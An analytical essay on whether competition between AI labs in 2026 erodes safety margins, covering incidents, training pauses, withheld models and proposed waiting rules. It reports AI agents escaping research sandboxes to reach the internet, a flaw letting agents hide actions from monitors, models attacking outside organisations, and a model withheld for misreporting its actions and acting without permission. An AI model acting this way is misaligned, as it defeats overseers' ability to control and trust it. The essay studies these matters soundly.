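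David Robinson, who was in charge of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, blames the company's culture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thinks OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, and he wants labs to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. He also says OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next and cannot take the care needed. This resembles Rasmussen's account of drift. Robinson worked at the company for more than three years, but he describes its speed more than the reasons for it.

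Organisational changes can weaken or strengthen controls. OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its biology and cybersecurity work into the teams that build the systems. The argument for the split, given in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, is that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. Something similar happened to the early warnings about the message board. The risk is that assessors who work alongside the builders will find it harder to tell them to stop.

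Pressure to grow is the hardest explanation to separate from competition. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make many of its employees rich and pay for further expansion. A company without rivals would also want to release products on time before such a sale. But OpenAI needs so much money partly because its competitors are spending heavily on computing power, so some of the pressure to grow comes from competition.

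### Why the link to rivals is hard to prove

Investigators can use computer records to establish that a monitor was switched off, but to explain why, they need to know what managers were thinking and what they would have done without a close rival. Few investigations try to find this out. METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the agents' behaviour. Their task did not include the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned repairs.

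METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which it thinks could take weeks or months. The Decoder lists questions such as which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The answers would help developers prevent another incident, but they might not show whether the lab had skipped a safeguard to keep up with a competitor.

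Employees who know why a test went ahead without monitoring could say so, but they take a risk if they do. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three call this a pretext and say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Whoever is right, the firings give other employees a reason to keep quiet.

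More than 1,200 lab employees signed a petition in the summer of 2026 stating that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The petition is good evidence that people inside the labs feel this pressure, but not that it caused any particular failure. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. It is also easier for an executive to blame pressure from rivals than to admit that his own staff decided not to act on an alert.

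Most of the available evidence is about equally likely whether or not competitors were the cause. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that OpenAI hurried its tests because of competitors and a 50 percent chance that it was trying to meet its own revenue targets. An instruction to finish in time for a release fits both explanations equally well, so the estimate should stay at 50 percent. An instruction to finish before a competitor's launch would be far more likely if competitors were the cause. If it were ten times as likely, the estimate would rise to about 91 percent.

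Nobody has published an instruction like that for any of these failures. The closest is the testimony that OpenAI shortened o3's testing because of its rivals, but the cut caused no known harm. The Hugging Face attack did serious harm, and OpenAI's executives had put the schedule ahead of better monitoring, but it is unclear from their reported reply whether they set that schedule with a competitor in mind.

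## Delays and restrictions that labs accepted

Labs have also paused training, withheld finished models and limited who could use them, sometimes to their own disadvantage. These decisions are the strongest evidence that competition does not simply erode safety margins. Most of the publicly known cases date from 2026, but if competition simply eroded margins, labs should hold back less as AI becomes more valuable.

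Earlier, in February 2025, Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) ("Anthropic's dilemma"), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, rivals were hurrying to launch their own models and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the launch anyway, a decision he described as painful. The delay gave the team time to settle the question before release. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

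### Holds in 2026

The table covers holds that the labs chose themselves. Dashes mark missing information.

| Hold | Length | Trigger | Cost the lab stated | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos, April | Nine weeks until a model of the same level went on general sale | Its ability to exploit hidden software flaws | — | That the public could not use it |
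| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Two weeks, but until 28 August for its largest run | Hugging Face attack | Significant delays to research | Very little |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its top models, September | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | — | A software flaw found during the pause, but not the dates |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Permanent | Poor results in alignment tests | — | That it never came out |
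| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon, September | — | — | — | That the public could not use it |
| Meta delays Muse, by September | — | Safety and security concerns | — | — |
| Anthropic delays its next model's pretraining, November | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | "Very substantial" in a close race | Very little |
| Anthropic makes new models wait before they help build successors, November | 14 days per model | Risk of AI research speeding out of control | — | Very little |

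According to Axios, Anthropic revealed on 7 April that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It gave Mythos only to selected partners. Fable 5, a model of the same level with strong safeguards, went on general sale on 9 June.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, for models it was preparing to release. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, six days after the largest run restarted. These dates come from OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026).

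The September pause was broader, because OpenAI's staff also stopped using the most capable models internally. OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, so anyone relying on its announcements would have thought the pause lasted 33 days instead of 11.

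Outsiders can check one detail of the pause. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents' flaws included one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli has since published a record of it. The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses they had found in the company's systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

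OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, 2026). Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz, who quotes The Wall Street Journal's interview with Jain, says OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so it did not lose all the work. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

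The evidence for Google and Meta is much thinner. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) describes restricted initial access to that model, but this is common for new products and may have nothing to do with safety. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the Muse delay in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He had an interest in showing that companies could be careful without a common rule.

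Anthropic's latest delays are the hardest to explain as a reaction to events. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes him as saying that no incident, or suspicion of one, had caused the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also postponed full internal use of one advanced model and paused general releases of new models.

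### Restrictions from outside

The US government ordered or requested the June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so they should be considered separately from restrictions that labs chose themselves. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for 19 days to comply with an export order, which doesn't show that it would have given up those sales voluntarily. Government action can also affect labs unequally, since that order covered only Anthropic's models.

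In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". If only OpenAI had to stop, its rivals could continue, and it would lose much more of its competitive position than under a rule that applied to all of them.

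Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon mixes the two categories, because the company chose the restriction and the government penalized it for doing so. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. This is one of the few cases where outsiders can see a lab losing a major customer over a restriction it refused to drop. But the restriction concerned acceptable uses of AI, and keeping it did not require Anthropic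 to slow down.

### The price of restraint

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival, or 12 to 23 percent of a six- to 12-month lead over a Chinese one. If METR is right that Anthropic now progresses about twice as fast as it used to, it now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it once did in 12.

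By waiting, Anthropic risks its position among the leading labs more than its finances. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, so six weeks of revenue would be $7.8 billion. That is an extreme upper limit on the immediate loss, since Anthropic continued to sell its existing models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion. He also finds that the founders' special class of shares lets them largely run the company indefinitely, so investors cannot easily replace its managers.

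To sell shares, Anthropic had to tell investors what could go wrong. In its prospectus (Form S-1), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, the company warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without "similar constraints". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* adds that models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of the previous quarter's revenue. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers, and it owes most of this whether or not it has a new model to sell.

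The 80 percent figure overstates how much revenue a delay would cost. Anthropic's existing customers switch to its new models, so those models would earn most of the revenue even if no customer had been thinking of leaving. But some customers could leave easily. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* ("Anthropic's prospectus contains both risks and demands for new models"), nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts.

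Anthropic also told investors that models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It warned that its ability to measure models' alignment "may decline" as models get better at hiding their objectives. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that the company might discover some abilities only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". These warnings support the view that the necessary safety margin is growing. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to test for longer, because a recall would cost it more than a delay.

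Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these statements are not measurements. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, as saying that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic also told investors the opposite in a draft that Reuters examined, writing that the market would reward trustworthy and safe AI, though it described safety work in the same draft as resource-intensive, with an unclear return.

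Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before. The rise does not show that investors approve of restraint, because the company had been on the stock market for 11 days, its price was already moving a lot, and nobody knows how the shares would have moved without the announcement.

### Fourteen days or ninety

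The prospectus and Amodei's essays conflict most over recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve this, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published five weeks after the filing, Amodei calls it dangerous and ill-advised for a company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. He wants a legally required waiting period before a new model can help build the next one, so that people have time to study it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research, but Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

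A waiting period hardly affects a slow research process but can dominate a fast one. Suppose a lab needs a certain number of days to build a model with its predecessor's help, and cannot start until the predecessor has finished its wait. The time from one model to the next is then:

| Days to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 180 | 194 | 240 | 270 |
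| 30 | 30 | 44 | 90 | 120 |
| 5 | 5 | 19 | 65 | 95 |

If each step takes 180 days of work, a 14-day wait makes it only 8 percent longer. If AI could do the work in five days, the same wait would make each step almost four times as long, and a 90-day wait would make it 19 times as long. The example overstates the effect because older models and human researchers can keep working in the meantime. Still, the rule slows Anthropic little now but would slow it much more once AI did most of the research, when the temptation to drop the rule would be greatest.

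Amodei has said that Anthropic will accept a 14-day wait on its own, and that he wants every American lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait is 16 to 23 percent as long, and the difference is the closest thing to a direct estimate of how much safety margin competition removes. Reuters, in a report carried by Global News, attributes the difference to the need to balance safety with investors' demand for new models. Anthropic replies that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

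The race models would predict this gap from a lab that takes the danger seriously and has only a small lead, but there are other explanations. The chief executive may have asked for 90 days knowing that Congress might never require them. He may also have chosen the longer period with more capable AI models in mind.

### Doubts about the holds

Only Anthropic knows whether it was ready to start pretraining in November. Training runs often start late because chips, data or software are not ready, and a company that was going to be late anyway could describe the delay as a safety measure. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and it has named work that it did during the delay. METR's evaluators could determine whether the company was ready if its training schedules are among the records they can see. Outsiders also cannot tell how much work OpenAI stopped during its pauses, or how much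 of that work it did later.

Critics also point to products that came out as planned. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, in response to the success of GPT-6 Astra, according to Dagens PS. Anthropic answered in its launch announcement that it wanted to slow down models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected to be possible soon, and that existing models were not the problem. This fits the essay's concern about what comes next, but it also means that the call for restraint did not apply to anything Anthropic was then selling.

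Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some researchers' warnings might be "PR" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares. But a few of the people giving those warnings gave something up to do so. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him publicly but thought the company was trying its best.

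Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares Anthropic's commitments with its valuation. Anthropic was worth $4 billion when it made its pledge to pause, $183 billion while the pledge was still in place, and $380 billion when it removed the pledge. The author does not claim that the rising valuation caused the removal, and a single change can't establish a pattern. Anthropic's models also became more capable as its valuation rose, so either could have made the pledge harder to keep.

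Amodei's defence is that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to follow its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it does not, and that it had little choice about some of its good decisions.

### Incidents and leads

Labs have mostly restricted releases after seeing test results, and have mostly paused training after accidents. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September each followed an incident with its own models, which makes them responses to failures rather than safety margins. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was separate from the models whose training it had paused, but it did so because of test results and before any customer had used the model. Anthropic likewise restricted Mythos because of its capabilities,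 and delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of concern about what it might do.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the main exception. The company denies that an incident caused it, but in July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, and OpenAI's experience had shown every lab how damaging poor monitoring could be. An incident can still make managers more careful four months later, even if it isn't the immediate reason for a delay.

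Withholding a model is not always a sacrifice for a lab, however. Altman called the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A coding assistant that hides what it has done is a worse product, so OpenAI would have had a reason to withhold the model even if it cared only about sales. Mythos is stronger evidence of restraint, because many customers would have paid for it and people other than those customers would have suffered most of the harm.

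Armstrong's model predicts that the leader will take the most precautions, which only partly matches what labs have done. Anthropic was probably ahead in hacking ability when it restricted Mythos. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a clear edge when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which would mean OpenAI held back while in second place. Anthropic's lead in November was also doubtful, since Google said that its Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranked first on one index of coding agents. None of the three companies has stayed ahead for long.

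The length of the holds fits the model better. In February 2019, OpenAI judged its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, and released it in stages over the rest of the year. At the time, it had almost no customers to lose and no rival selling something similar. No lab in 2026 is known to have kept a model with a new level of capability from the public for nearly as long. The holds of known length lasted from 11 days to nine weeks, short enough for a lab to remain among the leaders afterwards. A lab can evidently use part of its lead for safety, as Carlsmith hoped, but these leads allow only short delays.

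### Whether rivals follow

A hold puts a lab at less of a disadvantage if its rivals hold back too. They did not do so in any obvious way:

| Hold | Rivals' launches in that time |
|---|---|
| Mythos, 7 April to 9 June | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to the general public |
| OpenAI's largest training run, until 28 August | An experimental version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash |
| OpenAI's top models, 20 September to 1 October | Claude Opus 5.5; Google also announced Gemini 4 Argon |
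| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The first of four Gemini 4 models that Google released from mid-October |
| Anthropic's pretraining, from November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon |

The DeepSeek release, which Bloomberg reported on 21 August, was only a test. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic had judged Mythos, a model with similar hacking ability, too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's caution reduced the danger for those two weeks. After that, an attacker who could get past OpenAI's safeguards could use GPT-5.5 instead.

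Labs plan launches months ahead, so most of these releases were not reactions to a hold. Anthropic, for example, must have finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 before OpenAI's pause began. A rival could also match a pause in training without anyone noticing, because outsiders would see the effect only months later and could not easily trace it to the pause. The table therefore shows that rivals kept selling, but it does not rule out other adjustments.

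After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top model until the end of the year unless OpenAI upgraded its own or someone else caught up. OpenAI would then have lost little by being careful. He advised against announcing the plan, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products can break antitrust law. By the end of November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released new models, and Anthropic had then paused its general releases.

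Labs have matched each other's promises more quickly than each other's pauses. Altman copied Amodei's pledge on outside evaluators the same day, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027. These promises require staff time and some loss of secrecy, whereas matching a six-week delay would set a company back six weeks.

### Asking for a common rule

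The labs usually explain that they cannot do much more alone. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development everywhere. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI employees who signed it, wrote that people must "coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. According to Mowshowitz, it also made clear in its prospectus that it would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but that its other pacing proposals had to apply to the whole industry.

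Fudan University summarises the argument for pausing only if others do, which is close to Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause. The argument is a good reason not to stop for years, but a weaker reason to reject short delays, since the labs have accepted several and remained among the leaders. It can also become an excuse. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A lab that believes this has reason to slow down somewhat even if no other lab does.

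American officials apply the same reasoning to countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. Amodei also rejects a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow a slower pace, and he supports tighter controls on chips to preserve that lead.

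The closest thing to a common rule so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to maintain internal safety controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. It has no legal force and does not require any company to hold anything back, but it could make a pause easier to verify if auditors could see when training stopped and restarted.

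Critics of stronger rules suspect the labs' motives. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that leading labs can afford "armies of lawyers" and would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reports his criticism, is openly hostile to Amodei, but the concern about incumbents is serious. If a 90-day wait delayed every lab equally, the leading lab would keep its lead, and a follower would lose the chance to catch up by moving faster.

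That concern is less convincing for the small companies critics usually have in mind. A waiting period for the most advanced models would not affect a company that makes video tools with older ones. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any reduction in AI companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company that wanted only to protect its market position would have little reason to support either policy.

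The labs' lobbying is better evidence of what they want than their essays are, and some of it conflicts with both accounts of their motives. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI should have welcomed such rules if they mainly kept out competitors, or if it wanted every lab to face the same limits, as Altman has said.
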